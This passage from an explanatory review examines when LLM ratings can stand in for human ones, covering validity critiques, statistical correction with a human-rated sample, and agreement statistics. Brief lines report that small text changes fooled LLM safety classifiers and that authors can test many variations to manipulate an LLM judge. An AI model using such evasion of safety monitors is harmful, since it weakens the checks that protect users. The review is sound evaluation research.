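Human ratings are useful here because they are independent of the LLM, so another independent check could do the same job. Dietz and colleagues describe one at Canva, a design software company. An LLM generates a document, some similar and dissimilar ones, and a query from an imaginary user trying to find the first document again. Nobody has to rate anything, because the LLM built the test around a known correct answer. Canva later tests promising changes on real users. This method works for search, but nobody can construct a poem whose originality is known in advance.

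Dietz and colleagues also object that researchers validate LLM judges on older search systems and then use them to evaluate newer ones. They quote the researcher Ian Soboroff, who argues that using an LLM to supply the correct answers sets a ceiling on performance. A system loses points if it finds a better document than the LLM would have chosen. An LLM could likewise mark down a story in a form that was rare in its training data.

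Human readers often dislike new forms too, and may be no quicker than an LLM to appreciate them. But if readers change their minds, a new panel will reflect the change, while an LLM's scores will stay much the same until its developer updates it. Someone who uses only the LLM would not notice that its scores no longer matched readers' judgments.

Dietz and colleagues accept LLM judges if researchers have recently checked them against real users' judgments and kept the judges from influencing the systems under test. They also propose a yearly competition with new topics, new systems, deliberately manipulated documents and fresh human labels.

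Human labels are a good check only if the assessors don't see the LLM's answers first. Dietz and colleagues cite studies that found people tend to go along with an LLM's answer even when it is clearly wrong. They suggest inserting some false labels and rewarding assessors who catch them.

### Weak evidence for LLM raters and for human ones

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM raters before testing them properly. It challenges four common assumptions: that LLMs can stand in for human raters, are capable evaluators, can safely be used at larger scale, and are cost-effective.

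The evidence for the first assumption is mostly correlation with existing human scores, and the comparison is often careless. For example, many researchers use SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people rated for fluency and three other qualities. The human raters compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5, with fluency defined as well-written and grammatical sentences. One later team had an LLM rate one summary at a time from 1 to 3, with the team's own definition. Another used scales up to 5 and up to 100, and labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. A third gave no definition. The LLMs and the people were therefore given somewhat different tasks, so a correlation between their scores is hard to interpret.

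The human scores also have problems. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, which found that researchers had no shared practice, gave vague instructions and often left their criteria undefined. If the human scores are poor, an LLM's correlation with them, whether high or low, is weak evidence of how well it judges. This part of the argument therefore supports collecting better human ratings rather than trusting existing ones.

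Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that LLMs are less capable evaluators than they seem. LLMs sometimes apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. The reasons an LLM gives for a score can sound plausible even when they aren't how it reached that score. In one study of LLMs that screen chatbot answers for safety, small changes to the text led a model to classify up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless.

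Such findings apply to particular models and may become outdated. Li, Zhou and Xu found a much weaker halo effect in newer models than in GPT-4. The vulnerability to manipulation may be harder to remove, because an author can privately test thousands of variations on an LLM but not on a human panel.

Part of the objection to scaling up is again circularity, because AI developers use LLMs to write training examples, grade them and evaluate the resulting model. Public collections such as SummEval may also be in an LLM's training data, so a high correlation with the human scores may partly reflect memorisation. Researchers can avoid this by using unpublished texts, but then they need people to rate them.

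Chehbouni and colleagues accept that LLM ratings are generally cheaper. They compare them with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers once praised as a cheap and scalable source of data. The quality of the data later declined, and critics objected to the workers' very low pay. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that LLM raters also cause harms, such as lost income for those workers and the environmental effects of running large models.

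These harms are relevant to whether an organisation should replace its raters, but they do not make an LLM's score of an essay less accurate. Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that replacement can also benefit people by sparing them from rating violent or abusive material.

### Disagreement as information

When raters disagree, researchers usually treat the disagreement as error and average it away. In their 2015 article *Truth Is a Lie*, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that this often discards information. Even careful raters may disagree because a text is ambiguous or the available categories do not fit it.

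Suppose six readers rate two stories from 1 to 5. All six give the first story a 3. Three give the second a 1 and the other three give it a 5. Both stories average 3, but an editor looking for something that some readers will love should choose the second. An LLM that gives each story a 3 predicts both averages correctly, but its scores don't show this difference.

The usual human consensus rating does not show disagreement among readers either, so this objection applies to single scores in general. But researchers with human ratings can go back to the individual scores, whereas an LLM's single score contains no record of who would disagree with it. Running the LLM repeatedly does not provide that record, because the runs do not reflect different readers' tastes.

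Some disagreement between raters is error. Random error lowers the correlation between two sets of ratings, and dividing that correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without the error. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, this correction raises the correlation between the students' and poets' ratings only from .22 to about .25, so random error explains very little of their disagreement.

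Other groups differ mainly in how harshly they score. Cseh and Jeffries describe a study in which film critics' ratings correlated very highly with those of novices, although the critics' scores were much lower on average. An LLM could predict both groups' ratings from a single ranking of the films, adjusted differently for each group, whereas for the poems it would need a separate ranking for each group.

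Chehbouni and colleagues worry most about contested judgments, such as whether a comment is hate speech. LLM raters tend to agree with one another more than people do, which looks like an advantage if human disagreement is error but a drawback if it reflects real differences of view. Dietz and colleagues add that LLM judges may favour dominant perspectives and penalise unconventional work. Researchers can instruct an LLM to answer as a particular kind of person, but Dietz and colleagues cite evidence that this has limited success.

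People may also disagree because they are rating different things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish between a broad concept, the specific definition a researcher adopts, and the instrument that applies it. Hate speech, for example, can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. If raters receive no specific definition, some may apply the first meaning and others the second, and their average score will measure neither.

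Once researchers have chosen a definition, an LLM may be able to apply it as consistently as people do. Wallach and colleagues want people outside machine learning, including members of marginalised groups, to be able to take part in that choice. Their argument is a reason to involve people in deciding what to measure, but an LLM could still do much of the measuring.

An LLM can also estimate how a group's opinions are divided instead of giving one score, as in Amin and colleagues' study of toxic comments, although its estimates were worse for narrowly defined groups. Researchers need ratings from each group to know how well an LLM estimates that group's opinions. Where raters live matters as well as their expertise. Hennessey and colleagues describe a study in which teachers in the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea rated work by local children. The teachers agreed well within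 each country, but that does not show that American teachers could have replaced the Korean ones, or that an LLM that matched the Americans would match the Koreans.

### Thermometers and the revision of standards

The circularity argument holds only if people can never reasonably correct their judgment with an instrument they accepted because it matched that judgment. The thermometer, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), is a counterexample.

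The makers of the earliest thermometers had no temperature scale to check them against. People could trust the devices partly because their readings generally rose when things felt warmer. Later, people trusted thermometers over their own sense of touch. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading, and most people believe it because it is hard to accept that the same water has two temperatures.

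Scientists also had evidence that did not depend on touch. Under controlled conditions, melting ice gave nearly the same reading every time, and so did boiling water, which provided two fixed points for a scale. Thermometers with different liquids still disagreed between those points. When a mercury thermometer reads 50 degrees, a water thermometer with the same fixed points reads about 26.

In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc compared thermometer liquids by mixing equal amounts of hotter and colder water. He assumed the mixture's temperature would be halfway between the two, and mercury's reading came closest. In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault avoided that assumption by testing whether thermometers of the same type still agreed when he varied their construction. Air thermometers agreed best. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with an imperfect standard,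 use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

LLM raters could in principle follow the same path, even though people first accepted them because they matched human ratings. Whether they can in practice depends on whether the quality being rated has regularities like the melting of ice.

Overall creativity has no obvious fixed points. The closest equivalent may be a set of works with agreed scores. In a study that Hennessey and colleagues describe, non-experts looked at 16 drawings alongside experts' ratings, then rated new drawings. Their average ratings correlated .91 with the experts'. But the scores of the 16 drawings were expert opinions, so the non-experts learned the experts' standard, and the method could not reveal errors in that standard. The same is true when researchers give an LLM scored examples or fine-tune it on human ratings.

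Agreement among LLMs would not pass a test like Regnault's either, because similar training could explain it. A better test would be to train models on entirely separate collections of text and see whether they still agreed. Even then, they might only have learned a taste that the writers of all the collections shared.

Wallach and colleagues note that contested concepts have no universally accepted scores to check a measurement against. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including whether a measurement's scores predict relevant outcomes. Some aspects of creativity have factual outcomes, such as whether an idea has appeared before or whether an engineering design works. Hennessey and colleagues write that supervisors' ratings in organisations correlate with some objective measures of creativity, such as the inventions that employees report. If an LLM's ratings predicted these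 outcomes better than experts' ratings did, across many tasks and workplaces, an organisation would have good reason to trust the LLM's ratings when the two differed.

For poems and stories, the outcomes available for checking a rating are mostly publication, prizes and lasting readership. An LLM might predict these better than a panel of poets, which would be evidence that the panel had misjudged what later editors and readers would value. But those editors and readers are also people, so the LLM would be correcting one group's judgment only by predicting another's.

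## The case for LLM ratings corrected by a human-rated sample

People can set the standard without rating every text. If a school board wants to know the average quality of 10,000 essays, an LLM can score all of them while teachers score a random 200. The board can compare the two sets of scores on those 200 to estimate the LLM's average error, then subtract that error from the LLM's average for all 10,000. Researchers who take this middle position treat an LLM rater as a cheap and consistent measuring instrument, but they need evidence of its accuracy for each new use.

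### Evidence for each use

Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, an article in the journal *Assessment*, propose three questions to answer before using an LLM to score a psychological test:

- Does the LLM agree with itself across separate sessions at least as well as people agree with each other?
- Does it agree with people about as well as they agree with each other?
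- Do its scores relate to outside variables in the same direction, and about as strongly, as human scores do?

The third question matters most when agreement is mediocre, because if an LLM and a person give nearly identical scores, any outside variable will relate to both sets of scores in nearly the same way.

Pimentel and Meyer tried this on the Rorschach, a test in which people say what they see in ten inkblots. Trained assessors code a response as morbid if it involves something damaged or sad, such as a butterfly with a broken wing. Pimentel and Meyer refined their prompt on 60 responses, half of them morbid. Then, without changing the prompt further, they had GPT-4.1 Mini code each of 2,176 responses from 84 other patients three times. Using new patients mattered because a prompt fitted to one set of responses may work only on that set.

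The LLM's three runs gave almost identical results. On single responses, its agreement with the assessors beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was .72 to .74, compared with .81 for student coders and .90 for experienced coders in earlier research. The LLM identified about 80% of the responses that the assessors had coded as morbid, but about 30% of the responses it coded as morbid were ones the assessors had not.

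Agreement was much better on the number of morbid responses per patient. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the totals were identical, was .94 to .95, about the same as between experts. Missed responses and false alarms partly cancel out in the totals. Psychologists interpret the totals, so the LLM performed very well for their purposes, but it would be a worse choice for anyone who needed each response coded correctly.

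For the third question, Pimentel and Meyer used five scales of low mood and anxiety from the MMPI-2, a long personality questionnaire. The LLM's totals correlated .59 to .71 with these scales, and the assessors' totals .54 to .65. Pimentel and Meyer do not conclude that the LLM is the better coder, because morbid content and low mood are different. If an LLM reacted to gloomy language in general, its totals might correlate well with low mood even though it applied the coding rules badly. Pimentel and Meyer had chosen these patients because earlier work had found a strong link between the two tests among them. The result therefore shows that the LLM's scores preserve a known pattern, but it is weaker evidence of how well the scores would work in other patients.

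An LLM that works well with one prompt may also fail when used carelessly with another. *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, which gave the Rorschach test to AI models, tried using a separate LLM to summarise their responses and count features in them. The summaries were plausible, but the LLM got basic counts wrong and missed many themes.

*Taking It Easy* (Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer, 2024) had already made a similar argument in organisational research. The researchers collected written comments on people's job performance from six sources, including a financial services company and a European wholesaler. The three researchers served as the expert raters, and two of them rated each of 1,043 comments for how favourable it was. GPT-4's scores correlated .84 on average with the mean of the two ratings. A smaller model fine-tuned on expert ratings reached .87.

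Speer and colleagues describe GPT-4 as more reliable than a single expert, whose reliability was .79. That comparison favors GPT-4 because they checked its scores against the average of two experts. If any two experts' ratings correlate .79, a third expert's ratings should correlate .79/√((1 + .79)/2), or about .84, with the average of the other two. GPT-4 was therefore about as good as a third expert, which is impressive for a model with no training on the task.

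Speer and colleagues also show how poorly such evidence can generalize. On their first set of comments, GPT-4's ratings correlated .88 with the experts', but when the cheaper GPT-3.5 scored the wholesaler's appraisals with a shorter prompt, the correlation was only .58. Most of the drop came from the change in texts. With the original prompt, the correlation on the wholesaler's comments was .70 for GPT-4 and .60 for GPT-3.5, and shortening the prompt lowered it by only another .02. The experts also agreed less with each other on these comments, which were complex and often full of company jargon.

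Speer and colleagues therefore advise relying on an earlier validation only if similar people wrote the texts under similar instructions, and preferably only if the model and prompt are also the same. For decisions about hiring or promotion, they recommend a new validation every time. The 133-point drop in essay scores between two versions of Claude shows why the model's version matters.

### Correcting an average

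Validation shows roughly how good an LLM's scores are. Researchers can also use the human ratings to correct the results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general method for doing this, which also works for medians, regressions and other statistics. For an average, the formula is:

corrected mean = LLM mean on all texts + mean of (human score − LLM score) on the human-rated texts

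Suppose an LLM gives 10,000 texts an average score of 3.9. People rate a random 200 of them and give an average of 3.4, while the LLM's average for the same 200 is 3.8. The LLM scored these texts 0.4 too high on average, so the corrected mean for all 10,000 is 3.9 − 0.4 = 3.5.

The corrected mean is higher than the 3.4 from the human ratings alone because the LLM gave the 200 human-rated texts a lower average than it gave all 10,000. The sample was probably a little weaker than the rest by chance, and the formula adjusts for this.

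The corrected mean is also more precise than the mean of the human ratings alone. Suppose that the standard deviation is 1.0 for the human scores, 0.6 for the LLM's and 0.7 for the differences between them. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance, is 1.0/√200 = 0.071 for the human ratings alone and √(0.7²/200 + 0.6²/10,000) = 0.050 for the corrected mean. People would have to rate about 400 texts, rather than 200, to get the same precision without the LLM.

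| Estimate | Mean | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of 200 texts | 3.4 | 0.071 | 3.26 to 3.54 |
| LLM ratings of 10,000 texts | 3.9 | 0.006 | 3.89 to 3.91 |
| Corrected mean | 3.5 | 0.050 | 3.40 to 3.60 |

The LLM's uncorrected interval is by far the narrowest, but it is centered too far from the human average. Rating another 10,000 texts with the LLM would narrow the interval further without moving it closer to that average.

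A bad LLM can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human ratings alone. If its scores in this example correlated only .2 with people's, the standard error would rise to 0.075. *PPI++ (2023)* solves this problem by using the data to choose how much weight to give the LLM's scores. A useless LLM gets a weight near zero, so the estimate is close to the ordinary average of the human ratings. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* explains that the estimate stays correct on average for any fixed weight, even if the LLM's scores are biased.

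The human-rated texts have to be a random sample, because the formula assumes that the LLM's average error on them is about the same as on the rest. Suppose the LLM scores native speakers' essays 0.8 too high and all other essays correctly, and each group wrote half of the texts. Its average error is then 0.4, but if the teachers rate only native speakers' essays, the formula will subtract 0.8 and give a corrected mean of about 3.1 instead of 3.5. Rating the first 200 essays to arrive, or the 200 that look most interesting, could cause the same problem.

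The basic method also assumes that nobody used the 200 ratings to develop the LLM rater. If researchers keep adjusting the prompt until the LLM matches those ratings, its error will be smaller on them than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. To avoid this, they can develop the prompt on separate texts, as Pimentel and Meyer did. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference (2023)* describes how researchers who train a model on their human ratings can use every rating for both training and correction. They train the model on some of the ratings, measure its errors on the others, and then swap the two groups.

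Finally, the formula treats the human ratings as correct. If all the raters are half a point too generous, the corrected mean will also be half a point too high, and the confidence interval will not reflect that error.

### Errors that distort comparisons

Researchers usually want to compare groups or test a hypothesis, and an LLM that agrees well with people overall can still distort the comparison. Suppose two schools each submit 1,000 stories, and people would rate half of each school's stories as original. An LLM's ratings match people's for every story from the first school, but it rates 200 of the second school's unoriginal stories as original. Its ratings match people's for 90% of all the stories, yet 70% of the second school's stories are rated original, compared with 50% of the first school's.

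In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression using labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

Their remedy, called design-based supervised learning, uses each human-rated text to represent similar texts that nobody rated. If people rate one text in 50, the method subtracts the predicted label from the human label for each rated text, multiplies the difference by 50, and adds the result to the predicted label. It then runs the regression on the adjusted labels. For a simple average, this is the same correction as before. Texts can have different chances of selection, as long as researchers know each text's chance and none is zero. For example, people could rate one in ten of the stories with unusual LLM scores and one in a hundred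 of the others, and the method would adjust for the different rates.

Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets, with 100 human labels for most of the comparisons. In one dataset, an LLM identified misinformation with 78% accuracy. The uncorrected estimate of its prevalence was off by 9 percentage points on average, and the confidence interval almost never contained the true figure. The corrected interval contained it 96% of the time. The typical error of the corrected estimate was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone. For toxic language, where the LLM was right only 57% of the time, the correction still removed the bias, but the LLM added almost nothing to the human labels. The typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone.

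More recent evidence suggests that uncorrected labels often lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking (2025)* repeated 37 social science labelling tasks with many plausible combinations of models and settings, then used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with highly capable models, the conclusion was wrong in 31% to 50% of cases, judged against the reference labels. Small changes in the setup could make an effect appear or disappear, so a researcher could try different prompts until one gave the desired result. Newer models may make fewer errors, but errors that differ between groups will still distort comparisons between them.

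When a label has only two values, such as pass and fail, researchers can also correct for each kind of error separately. Suppose an LLM passes 90% of the essays that teachers would pass and 20% of those they would fail. If it passes 55% of a large batch, the teachers would have passed about half, since 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges (2026)* builds both error rates into its estimates and can let them vary by kind of text, which would help with the two schools.

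When an LLM judges other AI models, its errors can even reverse a ranking. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for true-or-false questions in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose that the judge answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 and ten more correctly, and Model B answers all 100 correctly. Model A's ten wrong answers match the judge's, so the judge gives Model A 90 points and Model B only 80. Dorner and colleagues found a milder distortion when Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on a multiple-choice test. It answered 79% of the questions correctly itself, but its labels still badly distorted the ranking.

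### How many human ratings an LLM can save

The saving depends on how closely the LLM's scores track the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb: the share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the LLM's scores and people's. If the LLM rates a very large number of texts, this works out as follows:

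| Correlation with human ratings | Human ratings saved | Ratings needed to match 1,000 without an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| .35 | 12% | 880 |
| .50 | 25% | 750 |
| .62 | 38% | 620 |
| .70 | 49% | 510 |
| .84 | 71% | 290 |

Li, Zhou and Xu found a correlation of .62 between the best LLM ratings and experts' ratings of knowledge work, and GPT-4 reached .84 on performance appraisals. Across 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas, no LLM did better than .35. An LLM could therefore save most of the human work on appraisals but very little on research ideas, where correcting its scores might not be worth the effort.

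Dorner and colleagues prove a stricter limit for LLMs that judge other AI models. It applies when scores have only two values, such as right and wrong, and the judge agrees with the correct scores at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. The squared correlation then cannot exceed one half, so the judge saves at most half of the human labels. They also prove that, with ordinary random sampling, no unbiased method can do better than the weighted correction.

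For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the judge also makes 100 errors. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones. The squared correlation is then 0.44, which makes each human label worth about 1.8 labels without the judge. In the worst case, the judge accepts everything, so it still agrees with the correct scores 90% of the time but doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

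In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the saving was usually well below half. When scores could take only two values, it exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of answering yes or no helped somewhat. The models tested are now old, but the proof applies to any judge that meets its conditions, including crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

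The limit does not apply if judging is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many errors as the model it evaluates, one human label could be worth up to four used without the judge. The limit also does not apply directly to student essays rated on a five-point scale, because the quality of the student's writing sets no comparable limit on the LLM's accuracy. In the example with 10,000 texts, the squared correlation is about 0.53, so the LLM ratings can reduce the number of human ratings needed by slightly more than half. But unless the correlation is perfect, extra LLM ratings make the corrected estimate more precise only up to a point, and going beyond it requires more human ratings.

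### Inferior standards and individual scores

People who want LLM ratings to replace human ones object that the correction preserves an inferior standard. In Rilke and Sliwka's typing experiment, for example, GPT-5-mini's ratings would have become much less accurate if they had been corrected with those of the supervisors who knew about the bonus. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* found that people label psychological qualities in text less accurately when their reasoning or emotional abilities don't suit the quality they are labeling. Someone poor at reading emotions may therefore supply poor corrections for an LLM that is good at it.

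This is a serious objection to correcting an LLM with whichever raters are available, but researchers can choose better raters when they need only a small sample. Five experts would have to give 1,000 ratings to cover 200 texts, compared with 50,000 to cover all 10,000. The reference scores also don't have to come from people. In the typing experiment, researchers could have corrected the ratings with the workers' actual results. For poems, the corrected ratings would estimate the average opinion of whichever group the researchers chose, such as poets or students.

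Defenders of human judgment object that the method corrects averages but not individual scores. In the example, subtracting 0.4 from each LLM score makes the LLM's average match the human average, but the differences between individual LLM and human scores still have a standard deviation of 0.7. If those differences are normally distributed, nearly half of the texts will remain more than half a point away from their human scores. Part of that gap is the human raters' own error, but a student can still get the wrong grade even when the class average is accurate.

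The adjusted labels in design-based supervised learning give the right average over thousands of essays, but they can't be used as individual students' grades. Suppose that people rate one essay in 50, and that one of these essays gets a 4 from the LLM and a 3 from a teacher. Its adjusted score is 4 + 50 × (3 − 4) = −46. Egami and colleagues say their method does not cover cases where individual documents need to be classified.

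Human ratings of a sample can improve individual LLM scores to some extent. If the ratings show that an LLM overrates long essays, researchers can lower its scores for long essays. But when errors follow no visible pattern, someone has to read each text to correct its score.

Pimentel and Meyer suggest a compromise for the Rorschach, in which an assessor would check only the two to four responses per patient that the LLM had called morbid, instead of reading all 20 to 30. This would remove most of the false alarms, but the assessor would never see the one in five morbid responses that the LLM had missed. A school could likewise have teachers re-mark every essay near the pass mark. They would also need to re-mark a random sample of the others to find out how many students the LLM had wrongly failed by a wide margin.

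## What agreement statistics show

How many human ratings an LLM can save depends on how strongly its scores correlate with people's, but even a perfect correlation does not mean that the scores are the same. Suppose that a teacher scores five stories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and an LLM scores them 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5. The correlation is perfect, yet the LLM's scores are 1 point too high on average and 2 points too high for the worst story. Common statistics for these ten scores range from 0.09 to 1:

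| Statistic | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Do the two sets of scores lie on a straight line? | 1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | Do they put the stories in the same order? | 1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) for consistency | How much of the variance comes from the stories, ignoring differences in overall harshness? | 0.80 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | How much comes from the stories, counting those differences as error? | 0.63 |
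| Quadratic-weighted kappa | How close are the scores, compared with chance, if large gaps count most? | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much less do scores of the same story differ than scores paired at random? | 0.55 |
| Cohen's kappa | How often are the scores identical, beyond chance? | 0.09 |

### Correlation

Pearson's correlation compares how far each score lies from its rater's average. If x stands for the teacher's scores, y for the LLM's, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is:

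r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Σ means the sum over all the texts. For the five stories, the top of the fraction is 5 and the bottom is √(10 × 2.5), which is also 5, so r is 1. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change r, because the formula uses only distances from the average. Halving the gaps between scores doesn't change it either, because the division removes differences in scale.

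Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to the texts' ranks instead of their scores. Without ties, it simplifies to 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. A school giving prizes to the best two stories needs only the right order. But if the school sets a pass mark of 3, two stories fail on the teacher's scores and none fail on the LLM's.

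### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts that get identical scores, but it can be high even when the LLM misses most of the texts that a person considers creative. Suppose a person and an LLM each sort 100 texts into creative and uncreative. Both call the same 90 uncreative and the same 2 creative. The person alone calls another 4 creative, and the LLM alone calls a different 4 creative. They agree on 92% of the texts, but the LLM found only 2 of the 6 that the person considered creative.

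Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The LLM and the person each call 94% of the texts uncreative and 6% creative, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887. Their observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. An LLM that called every text uncreative would agree with the person more often, on 94% of the texts, but its kappa would be 0.

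The same number of disagreements gives a much higher kappa when the categories are equally common. If the two raters agreed that 46 texts were creative and 46 were uncreative, and each rater called 4 of the other 8 creative when the other did not, kappa would be 0.84. A low kappa can therefore mean that the raters are careless or that the texts hardly differ. Readers need to see how often each rater used each category to tell which is true.

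Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK), the usual statistic in essay scoring, instead gives each disagreement a weight equal to the squared gap between the scores:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

For numerical scores, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) equals 2 × covariance / (variance of x + variance of y + squared difference between the averages). The covariance is the average product of the two raters' distances from their own averages. For the five stories, QWK is 2 × 1 / (2 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.57. QWK equals Pearson's correlation when both raters have the same average and spread. If the correlation is positive, a difference in either makes QWK lower than the correlation.

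Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic, but it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and scores that are categories, ranks or numbers:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, disagreement is again the squared gap between two scores. This gap averages 1.5 between the teacher's and LLM's scores for the same story, and 3.33 between two scores drawn at random from all ten. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.5/3.33, or 0.55.

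### Single and averaged ratings

The ICC comes from splitting the variance in a set of ratings into three parts. T is the variance due to real differences between texts, R is the variance due to some raters being harsher than others, and E is everything else. There are four common versions:

| | One rater | Average of k raters |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | T / (T + E) | T / (T + E/k) |
| Absolute agreement | T / (T + R + E) | T / (T + R/k + E/k) |

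For the five stories, the standard estimates are T = 1.25, R = 0.44 and E = 0.31, which give 0.80 for consistency and 0.63 for absolute agreement. If the school averaged the teacher's and the LLM's scores, these would rise to 0.89 and 0.77. Consistency is below 1 despite the perfect correlation because the LLM's scores are half as spread out as the teacher's.

Cronbach's alpha, the usual reliability check in the Consensual Assessment Technique, is the intraclass correlation (ICC) for the consistency of the judges' average score. It therefore leaves out rater variance (R) and divides error variance (E) by the number of judges.

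Papers often label versions of the ICC with two symbols in brackets. The first is usually 2 for absolute agreement or 3 for consistency, and the second is 1 for a single rater or k for an average. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports a modest ICC(3,1) of .49 to .55 for its human raters, but their averaged ratings were acceptably reliable. Averaging three raters would raise .49 to .74. The averaged ICC is the right figure for someone who will use the average, but it doesn't show that any one rater is reliable, and comparing it with a figure for a single LLM would put the LLM at an unfair disadvantage.

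### When the human scores are noisy

Even a perfect LLM cannot correlate perfectly with human scores that contain random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in the human scores that reflects the true score. The highest expected correlation with those scores, called the noise ceiling, is the square root of their reliability. If half of the variance is error, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71.

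A study of legal writing shows how low agreement can be. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A proper analysis has four steps, including deciding whether the state's action was lawful. Three senior law students compared GPT-5.4's analyses with the Court's own reasoning and scored each step from 1 to 5 for comprehensiveness, or 0 if it was missing. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) did the same.

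Krippendorff's alpha for comprehensiveness was 0.41 among the LLM judges but 0.09 among the students. The judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average (0.16 for Claude, 0.24 for DeepSeek and 0.33 for GPT-5.5). Raina and colleagues conclude that the LLM judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

The students' scores were too noisy to support such a firm conclusion. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Amabile used for panels of judges, estimates the reliability of an average from that of one rater. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), about 0.23. The cap on a judge's correlation with that average is √0.23, about 0.48, so even a flawless judge would probably have seemed only moderately good.

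The expected correlation for a fourth student is lower still, at about 0.14. This is the square root of the product of one rater's reliability and the panel's, √(0.09 × 0.23). All three LLM judges did at least that well, so by this standard any of them could have replaced a student without loss. The standard is low, though, because a single student's scores are mostly noise.

Noise in the students' scores doesn't fully explain Claude's disagreement with them. Its correlation of 0.16 is only a third of the cap, and its scores averaged about a quarter of a point lower than theirs. The cap also isn't evidence that the LLM judges were right where they differed from the students. The judges might have agreed with one another because they all scored legal reasoning accurately, or because they all favoured the same features of GPT-5.4's prose. But they agreed little on conciseness, where alpha was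 just 0.08, partly because DeepSeek was lenient and Claude was strict.

Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to scores bunched at the top of the scale. The students were within one point of each other on 87% of the comprehensiveness scores, but when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, chance alone produces most of that agreement. Although the bunching explains the low alpha, the students' average score is still a poor standard for deciding which analyses were better if they chose between 4 and 5 mostly arbitrarily.

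A few texts can account for much of the difference between how closely human raters agree with each other and how closely LLMs do. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three examiners and three LLMs grade the same 15 answers from a Thai bar exam. The average weighted kappa was 0.47 between two examiners and 0.71 between two LLMs. Most of this difference came from three answers on a point that the regulations did not settle. On the other 12, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLMs. The examiners may have disagreed about those three answers because the law was unclear, in which case the LLMs' agreement would not indicate better judgment.

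In some studies, random error in the human scores cannot explain any disagreement between an LLM and the human average. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an averaged ICC of 0.996, which puts the cap on agreement with their average at almost exactly 1.

### Correcting for noise

Researchers sometimes divide an LLM's correlation by the cap to estimate how well it would match an infinitely large human panel. This correction raises GPT-5.5's correlation from 0.33 to 0.69, which makes a weak result look respectable. The correction has less effect when the human scores are more reliable. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) used ratings of how safe places look. Its cap was 0.74, so the correction raised a model's correlation only from 0.26 to 0.36.

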